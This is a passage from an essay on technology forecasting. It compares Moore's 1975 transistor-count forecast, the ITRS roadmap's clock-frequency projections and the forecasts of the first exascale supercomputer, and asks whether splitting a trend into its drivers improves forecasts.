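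That left dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard type of main memory, which stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor. Intel had introduced a 16-kilobit DRAM in 1975 with about as many components as the CCD, so the new trend starts from the same point even if the failed CCD is excluded. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) notes that on the old trend a 64-kilobit DRAM should have appeared in 1976. It became available in 1979, so capacity had quadrupled in four years, which is a doubling every two years.

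The table starts from 32,768 components in 1975 and applies each rule up to 1985, the end of Moore's ten-year horizon. One check on the results is the one-megabit DRAM that Intel had developed by around then, when it left the memory business. That chip had about 2.1 million components, counting two per bit.

| Rule applied from 1975 | Components in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Annual doubling continues | 34 million |
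| Moore's forecast: annual doubling to 1980, then every two years | 6 million |
| Area and line width only, from 1975 | 1.9 million |
| Doubling every two years, from 1975 | 1.0 million |
| One-megabit DRAM | 2.1 million |

Extrapolating the overall trend in chip complexity overshoots by a factor of 16. Moore's published forecast overshoots by a factor of nearly three, entirely because it put the slowdown five years away. Extrapolating only chip area and line density, the two drivers without a known ceiling, comes within about 10 percent. Some of that precision is luck, since moving the date of the megabit chip by one year changes the comparison by half. In 1995 Moore reached the same conclusion from a plot of twenty years of chips. The slope had changed immediately, and it matched the product of those two drivers better than it matched his two-year rule.

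Whether "every two years" was right depends on the type of chip. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) gives about two years for logic chips such as microprocessors and about 18 months for memories, which are simpler to design. Tuomi shows that the rate for processors varied a lot. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The counts then jumped when Intel moved more cache onto the chip. The average doubling time over several decades is still about two years.

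Semiconductor Digest calls the two-year forecast too pessimistic, on the grounds that area and line width were adding closer to 60 percent a year than 50. This seems to misread Moore's 1995 paper, in which 60 percent is the share of past progress that came from area and line width. A 60 percent share of an annual doubling is 52 percent a year, or a doubling every 20 months. The two-year forecast was still too slow for memory chips, but by less than the magazine supposed.

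A more serious objection is that Moore later changed his explanation. Tuomi reports that in 1979 Moore emphasized design, because engineers could not define and design products that used all the components a factory could make, and design costs were overtaking manufacturing costs. If design problems slowed the trend, Moore's 1975 forecast got the slope right but the cause wrong. But design difficulty mainly explains why most chips fell far below the maximum, some by a factor of a thousand. Memory chips slowed down too, though they repeat one simple cell many thousands of times. The loss of the cleverness factor remains the better explanation for the slowdown in the chips that set the record.

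### "I knew too much"

Moore put the slowdown later in his forecast because of what he could see inside Intel, and wrote in 2006 that he "knew too much." In 1975, a 64-kilobit CCD was almost ready to announce and a 256-kilobit version was in development. Going from 16 to 256 kilobits takes four doublings, enough to keep complexity on the old trend until about 1979, so he allowed five years for the slope to change.

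Moore's inside knowledge makes his forecast a weaker test of the method. The last point on the 1965 plot was also an unreleased product, so in both years he had information his readers lacked. As an Intel executive, he knew that his engineers were running out of space to save, so he was partly reporting a slowdown as well as predicting one. Outsiders using the same three-way split without that knowledge might have extrapolated the cleverness factor along with the other two and still predicted annual doubling.

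However, the inside information about timing made the forecast worse. Moore's reasoning came from the same source as that information, so the two are harder to separate than he suggested in 1995, when he said he should have trusted his reasoning and ignored the upcoming products. He concluded from the CCD both that little space was left to save and that the old pace would last a few more years. The first conclusion was based on geometry and held even though the product failed. The second depended on particular chips reaching the market on schedule, and a problem with packaging material stopped them.

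A forecaster can therefore predict that a residual will run out if its limit is measurable, as it was for unused chip area. The date is much less certain because it depends on which products use up the remaining capacity and when. Few residuals have a measurable limit, and the one usually credited to algorithms in AI has no obvious equivalent of a fully packed chip.

The ceiling also applied less widely than Moore's paper suggests. Memory arrays were close to full in 1975, but processors had far more unused space. Danowitz and colleagues found that processors became more tightly packed up to 2005, which shows that cleverness could still increase their density decades later.

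### Area and density in later decades

From 1975 to 1995 the two remaining drivers, finer lines and larger chips, stayed close to the trends Moore had plotted. Moore found that density from finer lines had grown at almost the same exponential rate for 35 years, rising several thousandfold. Chip area grew slightly more slowly than before 1975, though the difference was within the error of the data. At the original rates, finer lines accounted for 54 percent of the log growth and larger chips for 46 percent.

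Density later became the main source of growth in complexity. For a long time, new manufacturing generations doubled density only about every three years, so larger chips had to supply the rest of the growth. Companies then shortened the interval to two years to get ahead of competitors, as Moore describes, and finer lines alone could double complexity every two years. By then the industry treated the trend as a target, which Moore and his associates had promoted, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020). In processors, area contributed far less than density, as the CPU DB figures show.

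Density also grew unevenly. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found six waves of growth between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. A forecaster watching only density could easily have mistaken one of these pauses for a break in the trend.

Not all of Moore's extrapolations of individual quantities proved correct. In 1975 he said that wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, had grown about as fast as the chips and would keep growing. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006, manufacturers were using wafers 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches.

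## Did the chip industry's roadmap foresee the end of rising clock speeds?

Moore based his 1975 forecast largely on what he could see inside one company. By 2001 the whole semiconductor industry was publishing forecasts of this kind in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Before clock frequency stalled, the roadmap split its growth into faster transistors and shallower logic, meaning fewer gate delays in each clock cycle, and gave figures for individual years. It correctly predicted that the gains from shallower logic would run out by about 2005. It also predicted that frequency would keep growing by about 17 percent a year after that, but frequency hardly grew at all.

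### How the industry wrote its roadmap

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, started the roadmap as a national document in 1992. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the first full international edition came out in 1999. New editions followed in odd-numbered years, with updated tables in between. According to Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002) in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, 839 experts volunteered for the 2001 edition. They came from chip makers, equipment and materials suppliers, universities and government research organisations, and worked in twelve groups, each covering a field such as chip design, packaging or lithography (printing the circuit pattern onto silicon).

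The groups forecast the quantities in their fields up to fifteen years ahead, in tables. Summary tables collected line widths, clock frequency, supply voltage, allowable power and cost. The roadmap is a good test of decomposition because specialists estimated the drivers separately and published their numbers beforehand.

The groups also coloured each cell by how confident they were of reaching the value. According to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007), white meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were refining it, and yellow that a known solution needed more development. Another marking stood for stopgaps that were good enough to start production. Red meant that nobody knew of a solution that could be manufactured, and engineers called these cells the "Red Brick Wall". The industry might still reach a red value, perhaps late, or might never reach it, and the summary tells readers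 to treat such numbers only as warnings. Kahng, who chaired the design group responsible for the frequency forecast, gave another definition in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), describing a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development.

### Two factors of 1.4

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) set out the design group's model of future processors. Like Horowitz a year earlier, it split the historical doubling of clock frequency each generation into a factor of about 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from shallower logic.

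The group expected the gains from shallower logic to end, for three reasons:

- A clock pulse needs time to rise and fall cleanly, so a cycle cannot be shorter than 6 to 8 gate delays.
- The flip-flop, a common circuit for holding a pipeline stage's result, costs 2 to 3 gate delays. That is at most a tenth of a 32-delay cycle but up to a fifth of a 16-delay one.
- The group judged that operations such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading the nearest cache put the practical limit at around 14 to 16 delays.

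Processors had gone from 32 gate delays per cycle in the 180-nanometre generation to 26 in the 130-nanometre generation. In the group's model, the number fell to 16 during the 90-nanometre generation, which the roadmap dated to 2004, and then stayed constant. After that, clock frequency would rise only as fast as transistor speed, unless designers found new kinds of circuit.

The published frequencies follow directly from this model. The roadmap measured transistor speed by the time a transistor's current takes to charge a small load, and one gate delay equals about 14 of these times. Kahng's slides give the values as 1.63 picoseconds for 2001 and 0.86 for 2005, so:

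- 2001: 1 / (26 × 14 × 1.63 ps) = 1.69 gigahertz
- 2005: 1 / (16 × 14 × 0.86 ps) = 5.19 gigahertz

The roadmap had clock frequency rising from 1,684 megahertz in 2001 to 5,173 in 2005. Transistors were to become 1.9 times faster and the logic in each cycle 1.6 times shallower, which together would triple the frequency, a growth rate of 32 percent a year. From 2005 to 2016, only faster transistors were to raise the frequency, and forecast growth averaged 17 percent a year. Separating the two drivers therefore put a break into the forecast that nobody could have found by extending the curve of past frequencies.

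### The 2001 forecast and the chips that followed

The 2001 edition forecast 3.088 gigahertz for 2003, which was almost exact, since Intel was selling a 3.2-gigahertz Pentium 4 that year. Its forecast for 2005 was 5.173 gigahertz, more than a third too high, because the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. It forecast 6.739 gigahertz for 2007. The fastest server chip that year, IBM's POWER6, was an outlier at 4.7 gigahertz, and the forecast was still 43 percent too high. Intel's new desktop processors ran at about 3 gigahertz, less than half the forecast.

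Extrapolating the whole trend would have been less accurate. Frequency had been doubling every two years, and at that pace, from the same starting point, it would have reached 6.7 gigahertz in 2005 and 13.5 in 2007. Splitting the trend into its drivers gives a 2007 forecast of half that figure, which was still too high.

The previous edition had come closer, at least for 2005. The trade site Design & Reuse reported in 2001 that the 1999 edition forecast a frequency of 2.1 gigahertz for that year, which chip makers were then achieving, and 4.15 gigahertz for 2005, 9 percent above the fastest Pentium 4. Some of this success was probably luck. Up to 2000, the roadmap's frequency model included the delay of wires in the critical path, the chain of circuits that sets the length of a cycle. The design group dropped wires from the model in 2001 because designers could divide long wires into pipeline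 stages too. The correction was sensible, since wires did not turn out to be what stopped clock speeds from rising, but the new forecast was less accurate.

The group predicted much more accurately what would replace rising frequency. It projected that the number of cores would double with each generation from 130 nanometres on. The roadmap assumed three-year generations, so core counts would double every three years, roughly the rate later found in the x86 family. The projected start date was somewhat early, since core counts in Rupp's data began to rise only in the mid-2000s. In a footnote, the group added that processor marketing would have to shift from frequency to throughput.

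The group also kept the area of processor chips constant, at 140 square millimetres for desktops and 310 for servers, whereas earlier editions had let chips grow. Its main reasons were power and cost, because affordable packages could not carry away the heat from additional logic. The group therefore already treated power as a limit on chip size when it forecast 6.7 gigahertz for 2007.

They saw extra cores partly as a way around that limit. If the software divides evenly, two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage can do the work of one core at full speed using a quarter of the switching power. The saving comes entirely from the lower voltage, because at an unchanged voltage the two slower cores would use as much switching power as the single fast one.

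### Revisions up, then down

The table compares what successive editions forecast for the same years, in gigahertz.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | | |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 5.2 | |
| 2007 | | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |

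The roadmap raised its frequency forecast in 2003, shortly before clock speeds stalled. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) forecasts 9.3 gigahertz for 2007, 38 percent more than the previous forecast, and 53 gigahertz for 2018. Most of the increase for 2007 came from a change in minimum logic depth. In ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003), the design group lowered the minimum from 16 gate delays per clock cycle to 12, because recent advances in circuits and architecture suggested that 10 to 12 were achievable. This change alone raises frequency by a third.

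The new floor was probably a fair estimate of what designers could do, since Hrishikesh and colleagues had already put Intel's 2002 processors at about 12 delays. But within a few years designers were lengthening the cycle again to save power, so the 2001 limit of 16 turned out to be closer to what they did, even though it had nothing to do with power.

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) repeats the 2003 argument almost word for word, including the floor of 12 delays. It still projects that frequency will rise as fast as transistor speed, at 17 percent a year, although frequency had already stopped rising by then.

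The large cut to the frequency forecast came in 2007. The frequency table in that year's *Executive Summary* starts at 4.7 gigahertz, half the figure forecast for 2007 four years earlier, and grows by about 8 percent a year. A note below the table gives two reasons: frequency had recently been slowing, and designers would have to trade speed for power to stay below an affordable maximum of 200 watts per chip. The group responsible for transistors kept its target of 17 percent annual growth in transistor speed. If transistors had met that target, a clock cycle at the forecast frequencies would have lasted more than 40 gate delays by 2022, compared with 12 in 2007. In effect, the forecast was now that designers would leave much of the transistors' speed unused.

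Even 8 percent was too high, since it leads to 11.5 gigahertz in 2019, when the processors in Rupp's data still ran at a few gigahertz. The 2011 edition reduced the rate to about 4 percent, with some changes in what it measured, and the 2013 edition kept that rate. By then, the roadmap acknowledged that its projections for more than five years ahead had repeatedly had to be cut.

### When power became a limit on frequency

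These revisions puzzled Nickel, a researcher who studied how the industry had dealt with the end of Dennard scaling. In each edition, the design group listed reasons why frequency could not keep doubling, and Nickel found that the limit on power did not appear among them until 2007. That would mean the group overlooked power until frequency had already stalled.

The original editions show a more gradual change. The 2001 list omits power, but a passage on power management elsewhere in the chapter states that affordable packages could not support frequency growth at its past rate. Manufacturers had doubled frequency in each generation but cut voltage to only 0.85 of its previous value, rather than the 0.7 of ideal scaling. The group calculated that, with existing designs, processors would exceed the power limit more than twentyfold by 2016.

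The group added heat to the list in the 2003 edition, writing that the thermal limits of affordable packages "discourage very deep pipelining". But a few lines later, it lowered the minimum logic depth, which allowed deeper pipelines. The group did not change its projections because of power until 2007. In that year's chapter on processors, it noted that maximum power had settled at about 120 watts, and it limited growth in frequency to a factor of 1.25 per generation.

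One reason for the delay may be that the problem appeared to shrink between 2001 and 2003. The group's estimate of how far processors would exceed the power limit fell from more than twentyfold to nearly fourfold. Over the same two years, the heat it expected packages to remove by the end of the forecast rose from 50 watts per square centimetre to 200. Most of the improvement therefore came from assuming better cooling. That assumption fits poorly with the rest of the 2003 edition. At 200 watts per square centimetre, a server chip of 310 square millimetres would produce 620 watts, but the summary table allowed only 300 watts in 2018.

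### The voltage forecast

The roadmap made a similar revision to its supply voltage projections in 2003, not in 2007 as Nickel wrote. The 2001 edition projected that high-performance chips would run at 0.7 volts in 2007 and 0.4 volts in 2016. The 2003 edition raised these figures to 1.1 and 0.8 volts, and the 2007 edition kept the 2003 voltages for every year that both editions cover.

The 2001 forecast depended on transistors that would barely have turned off. The transistor group wanted speed to keep growing by 17 percent a year as voltage fell, which required a lower threshold voltage. Kahng's slides show the planned threshold falling from 190 millivolts in 2001 to 50 in 2007 and 3 in 2013. Planned leakage per unit of transistor width rose a hundredfold by 2007 and a thousandfold by 2016. Horowitz and colleagues later calculated that the best threshold for a 1-volt circuit was about 180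 millivolts, close to the plan's 2001 value.

By its 2003 edition, the roadmap forecast that voltage would fall much more slowly than earlier editions had planned. Clock frequency stopped rising because voltage, the driver behind it, nearly stopped falling, and the roadmap reflected this around the time it happened. Yet the same edition raised the forecast for clock frequency.

### Targets or predictions?

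Nickel asked several people in the industry whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict the end of rising clock speeds, or whether the earlier numbers had been ambitious targets that the authors kept until missing them was inevitable. Most people replied by explaining the physics of Dennard scaling. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question. He said that he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, that predicting the future was difficult, that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game, and that Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

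The 2007 summary gives some support to the idea that the numbers were targets. It describes the ITRS as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the work. A target can be useful even if nobody reaches it, because suppliers have to start developing equipment years before a chip maker needs it. Aiming too low could be worse for them than aiming too high.

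But the roadmap also calls itself the industry's "best current estimate" of its research needs, and the 2007 summary accepts using the roadmap's numbers to guide forecasts where manufacturers know a solution or an acceptable workaround. The stated reason for cutting the frequency forecast was that frequency had recently slowed. A forecaster would make that revision in response to new data, whereas a research target would not need to change merely because the industry had missed it for a few years.

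The transistor speed figures were both a target and an extrapolation. Kahng's slides give the industry's goal as growth of about 17 percent a year and describe this as the historical rate. The transistor group then worked out what voltage, threshold and leakage the goal would require. The design group split its frequency forecast into logic depth and transistor speed, but it had an argument only for where logic depth would stop falling. For transistor speed, it still extrapolated the past rate.

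### What the summary tables implied about frequency

Targets still have to be achievable together, and this can be checked with the power equation. If a chip has a fixed area and the same share of its circuits switches in each cycle, then:

growth in frequency = growth in allowed power / (growth in voltage² × growth in capacitance per unit area)

Capacitance per unit area rises roughly as features shrink. Both editions showed the leading feature size falling from 100 nanometres in 2003 to 65 in 2007. The other figures are the roadmap's values for high-performance chips.

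| Growth factor, 2003 to 2007 | 2001 edition | 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed power | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Capacitance per unit area | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Frequency that fits the allowed power | 1.68 | 0.98 |
| Frequency in the roadmap | 2.18 | 3.12 |

The 2001 voltages would have allowed frequency to grow by about two thirds in four years, which is substantial but less than the roadmap projected. The 2003 voltages would have allowed no growth in four years and only 6 percent by 2018, from 3.0 to 3.2 gigahertz, while the roadmap projected 53 gigahertz for that year.

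The calculation is rough and has the benefit of hindsight. It assumes that chips were already at the power limit in 2003. It also leaves out leakage, which would lower the result, and savings such as stopping the clock in idle circuits, which would raise it. But Borkar had published the same kind of calculation in 1999, and the 2003 edition's summary tables contained all the figures for this one.

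Splitting frequency into transistor speed and logic depth accounted for the end of the gains from logic depth, because logic depth was a term in the formula and its limit could be measured in gate delays. The split did not account for the effect of voltage, which is in neither term. Gates kept getting faster after 2005, so even a perfect forecast of gate delay would have led to a forecast of rising frequencies. Kahng's paper on how the roadmap was made lists both maximum clock frequency and total chip power among the quantities set by the same design group. Until 2007, however, the group did not make its frequency forecast fit within the power limit.

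## Which forecasts of the first exascale supercomputer came closer?

Processors never reached the clock frequencies that the roadmap predicted, so nobody can say how many years early those forecasts were. The first exascale supercomputer is a clearer test because it did arrive, in 2022. Some forecasters had estimated its date by extending the trend in past speeds, while engineers had studied its drivers one at a time.

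Each second, an exascale supercomputer performs a billion billion (10¹⁸) floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications of 64-bit numbers. This speed is called an exaflop, and a petaflop is a thousandth of it. The usual ranking is the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. Its editors, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, rank machines by measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations (*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, 2015).

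### Extending the record

Supercomputers reached a gigaflop in 1985, a teraflop in 1997 and a petaflop in 2008, so these thousandfold increases took 12 and 11 years. A chart in Borkar's *Exascale Computing* (2013) shows the next one taking 10 years, which puts the first exaflop in 2018. Strohmaier and colleagues found that performance on the TOP500 list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008, or about a thousandfold every 11 years. At that rate, the first exaflop would come in 2019, 11 years after the first petaflop.

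Planners used similar dates. Lucas (2007), in *Exascale Computing Study*, asked what research an exascale machine would need "circa 2018", and *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* assumes delivery in 2018 for under $200 million. According to The Next Platform, the American target date later slipped to 2020 and then to 2023–2025. Jack Dongarra, another of the list's editors, said in 2014 that the United States would probably get there around 2022. He was right, but the slowdown was already visible in the list when he made the forecast.

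### The 2008 study of the drivers

In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked whether engineers could build an exascale machine by 2015. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, led a group of 22 experts that included Borkar. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the group's 2008 report, which limits the machine to 500 racks and its computing equipment to 20 megawatts. The group projected trends in logic, memory, data links and cooling separately, then combined the projections in complete designs.

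The power limit translates directly into an energy budget:

power = operations per second × energy per operation

At an exaflop, each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation adds a megawatt, so the budget was 20 picojoules per operation. Kogge (2011) recalls in *The Tops in Flops* that arithmetic circuits then used about 70 picojoules per operation and that engineers could expect to reach 5 to 10 within a decade. Moving data was the harder problem. Each operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so almost 200 bits have to travel to or from memory, probably several times. The group expected a conventional design in 2015 to use a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, so the machine would draw 1 to 10 gigawatts.

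William Dally, then at Stanford, worked out a more radical design that lowered the chips' voltage to 0.5 volts to save energy and attached memory directly to each processor. Each processor had 742 simple cores running at 1.5 gigahertz. The complete machine would have filled 583 racks and needed 67 megawatts, more than three times the limit. That power estimate was optimistic because it assumed that programs would seldom fetch data from distant memory. A later study put the power closer to 500 megawatts.

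The other projections were also discouraging:

- **Memory.** Dally's machine had room for only 3.6 petabytes. The group thought an exascale machine needed about 10 petabytes to run Linpack in a reasonable time, and at least ten times more for a broad range of problems.
- **Concurrency.** With clock frequency flat, extra speed had to come from more operations at once. The design had 166 million cores, but real programs typically used only 5 to 10 percent of a supercomputer's peak speed. Kogge feared that a thousandfold increase on paper would yield only a 10- to 100-fold increase in practice.
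- **Failures.** The machine would contain over 4 million chips, and low voltage would make them more prone to errors. Operators normally save copies of memory at intervals and restart from the last copy after a fault. Richards and Campbell call this practice "a non-starter" at exascale.

The group's answer for 2015 was no, and it did not name a year in which the answer would become yes. But in *Exascale Computing*, a talk on the study's results, Kogge (2009) said that gradual improvement of existing designs would produce an exascale machine in "at best 2020ish", with limited memory and a power draw above 20 megawatts. Two years later he wrote that readers should not expect one "anytime soon" and that success would take a decade or more of coordinated work.

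JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, revisited the question in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013). After examining trends in processors, memory and energy, it judged that engineers could probably build a machine with a peak performance of one exaflop within 6 to 10 years, using no more than 20 megawatts. It warned that such a machine would be short of memory capacity and bandwidth.

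### Frontier in date and megawatts

TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* announced on 30 May 2022 that Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had reached 1.102 exaflops. Its efficiency was 52.23 gigaflops per watt, so it drew 21.1 megawatts during the test. Alcorn's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* reports that it uses 29 megawatts at full load.

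The table compares the forecasts with this result. The extrapolation from 2012 starts from that year's fastest machine, at 17.6 petaflops, and uses the average growth factor of 1.89 a year that Strohmaier and colleagues calculated for top-ranked machines.

| Forecast | Data up to | First exaflop | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 record extended | 2008 | 2018–2019 | none given |
| Dally's design | 2008 | 2015, if built | 67 MW |
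| Kogge, gradual improvement | 2009 | 2020 at the earliest | above 20 MW |
| TOP500 record extended | 2012 | 2019 | none given |
| JASON | 2013 | 2019–2023 | up to 20 MW |
| Frontier | | 2022 | 21.1 MW |

Extrapolating the record gave a date three or four years too early. JASON's range included the correct year, and its midpoint was only a year early. Kogge's lower bound, "2020 at the earliest", also held. But a five-year range is easier to hit than a single date, and Kogge's bound would have been equally correct if Frontier had arrived in 2035.

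The forecasts also predicted different things. Extending the TOP500 record gives a date for a Linpack score but doesn't predict the machine's power use, size or price. Kogge's group had to judge whether a machine was feasible by a fixed date within fixed limits, and correctly concluded that it was not. JASON forecast peak speed, which is easier to reach than the same score on Linpack.

Power needs a more careful comparison, because Frontier benefited from seven more years of progress than Dally's design would have had. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares the design with Summit, Oak Ridge's 2018 supercomputer. Summit achieved 14.7 gigaflops per watt, close to the 14.9 estimated for the design. A machine 6.7 times as large as Summit would have reached an exaflop on about 67 megawatts. The estimate was therefore about right for 2018, three years after its target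 date of 2015.

The same calculation partly supports the extrapolated date. Someone willing to pay for roughly 1,700 of Summit's cabinets, and the electricity to run them, could have had an exascale machine in 2018.

### Which projections held up

Kogge and Dally's own report card credits the study with predicting that clock speeds would stay flat, machines would use large numbers of simple cores, memory would be stacked close to the processor, and moving data would dominate energy use. Frontier also needs close to a billion operations in progress at once, as the study had projected. Total clock cycles per second in the fastest machine had risen only about 14-fold since 2008, so most of the thousandfold gain in speed came from doing more arithmetic in each cycle.

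The study did not predict how designers would organize that arithmetic. Dally's machine used one kind of processor, with four arithmetic units in each core. Each Frontier node (a group of processors that share a network connection) has one conventional processor and four GPUs (Kothe, 2023, *Exascale Reflections*). A GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at a time, so Frontier needs far fewer separate cores for the same amount of arithmetic.

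Frontier has just over 9,000 nodes, while Dally's design had about 224,000. Those nodes needed a vast number of network connections, and moving data between them took too much of the power. Using fewer, larger nodes reduced the power needed for this and made the parallelism easier to handle. OLCF's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) reports that the largest application in 2009 ran only about 100,000 operations in parallel, and that nobody then knew how to manage a billion. Exascale still required a billion, but programmers could divide their work among thousands of large nodes and let the GPUs handle the finest divisions.

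Cooling improved more than the group had expected. Dally's design allowed 150 watts for each processor and its memory, and engineers later cooled 500-watt chips. Failures did not prevent an exascale machine either, although JASON warned as late as 2013 that, without aggressive engineering, one might run for only tens of minutes between interruptions. Having fewer nodes probably also helped limit failures. The half-volt supply was a poor assumption, since Kogge and Dally found that voltage had stopped falling.

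The worries about memory were justified. Frontier has roughly 10 petabytes of memory, about three times as much as Dally's design. That is enough for Linpack but far below the 50 petabytes that JASON had considered realistic. Memory per unit of speed fell more than tenfold between 2008 and 2022, but this hardly affects Linpack scores, which depend very little on memory performance. Kogge and Dally therefore conclude that Frontier met the exascale goals for programs dominated by arithmetic, but not for programs limited by memory. The estimate of 500 megawatts also concerns programs limited by memory, so Frontier's Linpack result does not refute it.

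### Why the TOP500 trend slowed

By the mid-2010s, the aggregate trend had visibly slowed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) reported that growth had been at historic lows for two years. Eight of the ten fastest machines dated from 2011 or 2012, making the top of the list older than it had ever been.

Strohmaier and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting performance into two drivers:

performance = performance per processor × number of processors

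Here, "processor" means a whole chip package, however many cores it contains. They used new machines without GPUs or other special processors so that the systems they compared were similar.

| Growth factor per year | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per processor | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Number of processors | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Product | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Measured on the TOP500 | 1.91 | 1.55 |

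The products match the measured rates closely. Performance per processor kept growing at the same pace, because additional cores made up for the stagnant speed of each core. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the number of processors per machine, whose annual growth fell from 29 percent to 7 percent.

An engineer worried about the end of faster clocks would have watched the processors and missed this. Power is a plausible explanation. Kogge wrote in 2011 that a modern supercomputer typically drew 4 to 6 megawatts. If the number of processors had kept growing by 29 percent a year and each had used the same power, such a machine would have needed 30 to 46 megawatts by 2019. It would also have cost several times more unless processors became cheaper. Strohmaier and colleagues did not test whether power or cost was the cause, and their sample excludes the GPU machines that led to Frontier.

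The analysis dated the break to 2008 but came seven years later, so it was a diagnosis and not an early warning. It also projected that performance would grow about 100-fold over the next decade instead of 1,000-fold. That pace equals a 25-fold increase in seven years, and the fastest machine improved 33-fold between 2015 and 2022, from 33.9 to 1,102 petaflops. Growth at the projected pace from the 2015 record reaches an exaflop in late 2022, within a year of Frontier. The result depends on the starting point, though. The same machine already led the list in 2013, and growth at that pace from 2013 reaches an exaflop around the end of 2020.

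Once the data included the slower growth, extrapolating the overall trend worked about as well as JASON's study of its drivers. JASON's advantage was that two years earlier, when the long-run trend still pointed to 2019, it had already allowed for a later date.

### How far one machine can settle the matter

The date of a record depends on which machines are bought and reported. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that, by many accounts, China had two exascale machines before Frontier, one of them for more than a year. Neither had been submitted to the TOP500 list. Counting them would cut the error of the extrapolated record to two or three years. With only one event to compare and errors of this size, a different purchasing decision could change the ranking of the forecasts.

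Frontier's power consumption is even weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because 20 megawatts was a target before it was a prediction. Al Geist of Oak Ridge recalls that vendors were given the goal of reducing power to that level. They had reason to keep improving efficiency until a machine met the limit, even if that delayed the machine.

The 2008 study may also have helped make some of its own gloomier projections wrong. Kogge reported in 2011 that government agencies had recognized the difficulties and were funding research to overcome them, and that research may have contributed to Frontier.

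## Are forecasts built from parts more accurate than forecasts of the whole?

One supercomputer is too small a sample to show whether splitting a trend generally improves forecasts. Statisticians and economists have studied the question with much larger samples, including consumer prices and the costs of dozens of technologies. Their results are easy to misread because a forecaster may want to predict the total's level in a future year, the date of its next break, or the driver that will cause that break.

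A forecast can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Agarwal and colleagues' data gave roughly the right date for the end of rapid growth in clock frequency, but the researchers expected logic depth to end it, and power did so first. Nearly all the general evidence is about forecasts of the level.

### When errors in the parts cancel

Economists traditionally preferred to model the parts. Robert Solow called "the belief in disaggregation" one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices", according to *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009). He was responding to Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches, who had argued in a 1960 article that aggregation is not necessarily bad.

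Modelling the parts would lose no accuracy if we knew exactly how each part behaves. But nobody does, so the equation for each part is wrong in some way, and the errors may offset each other in the total. For example, if a chain of shops records a sale at the wrong branch, one branch's figure is too high and another's is too low, but the chain's total is still correct.

Errors in the parts cancel less when they are positively correlated. Suppose a total has four equal parts and the forecast for each part is typically off by 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the forecast of the total is typically off by 5 percent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is typically off by about 8 percent, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, by 10 percent.

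*Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar, 1989) extends Grunfeld and Griliches's criterion to allow for such correlations and applies it to employment in forty British industries. It firmly rejects the hypothesis of perfect aggregation, under which the total contains all the useful information in the parts. The industry data therefore held information that the total lacked, though a forecaster with limited data might not have been able to use it.

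### What splitting changes in the arithmetic

For drivers that multiply, splitting may not change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster extends each driver at its average log growth over the past ten years. These averages add up to the average log growth of the total, so the forecast from the drivers matches the forecast from the total. The two differ only if the forecaster expects some driver to depart from its past average, as Moore did in 1975 when he judged that gains from cleverness in circuit and device design would run out.

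Costs are different because they add. If half the cost of a $100 product falls by 10 percent a year and the other half never changes, the total falls by 5 percent a year at first. Extrapolating that rate gives $36 after twenty years. Forecasting the halves separately gives $56, because the fixed half makes up a growing share of the total. The total's decline slows every year even though both halves stay on trend.

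*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) breaks the cost of electricity from coal into components and tracks each one separately. Farmer and Lafond summarise the results in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). Building the plant and buying the fuel each made up roughly 40 percent of the cost. Construction costs fell until about 1980 and then rose. The price of coal fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend.

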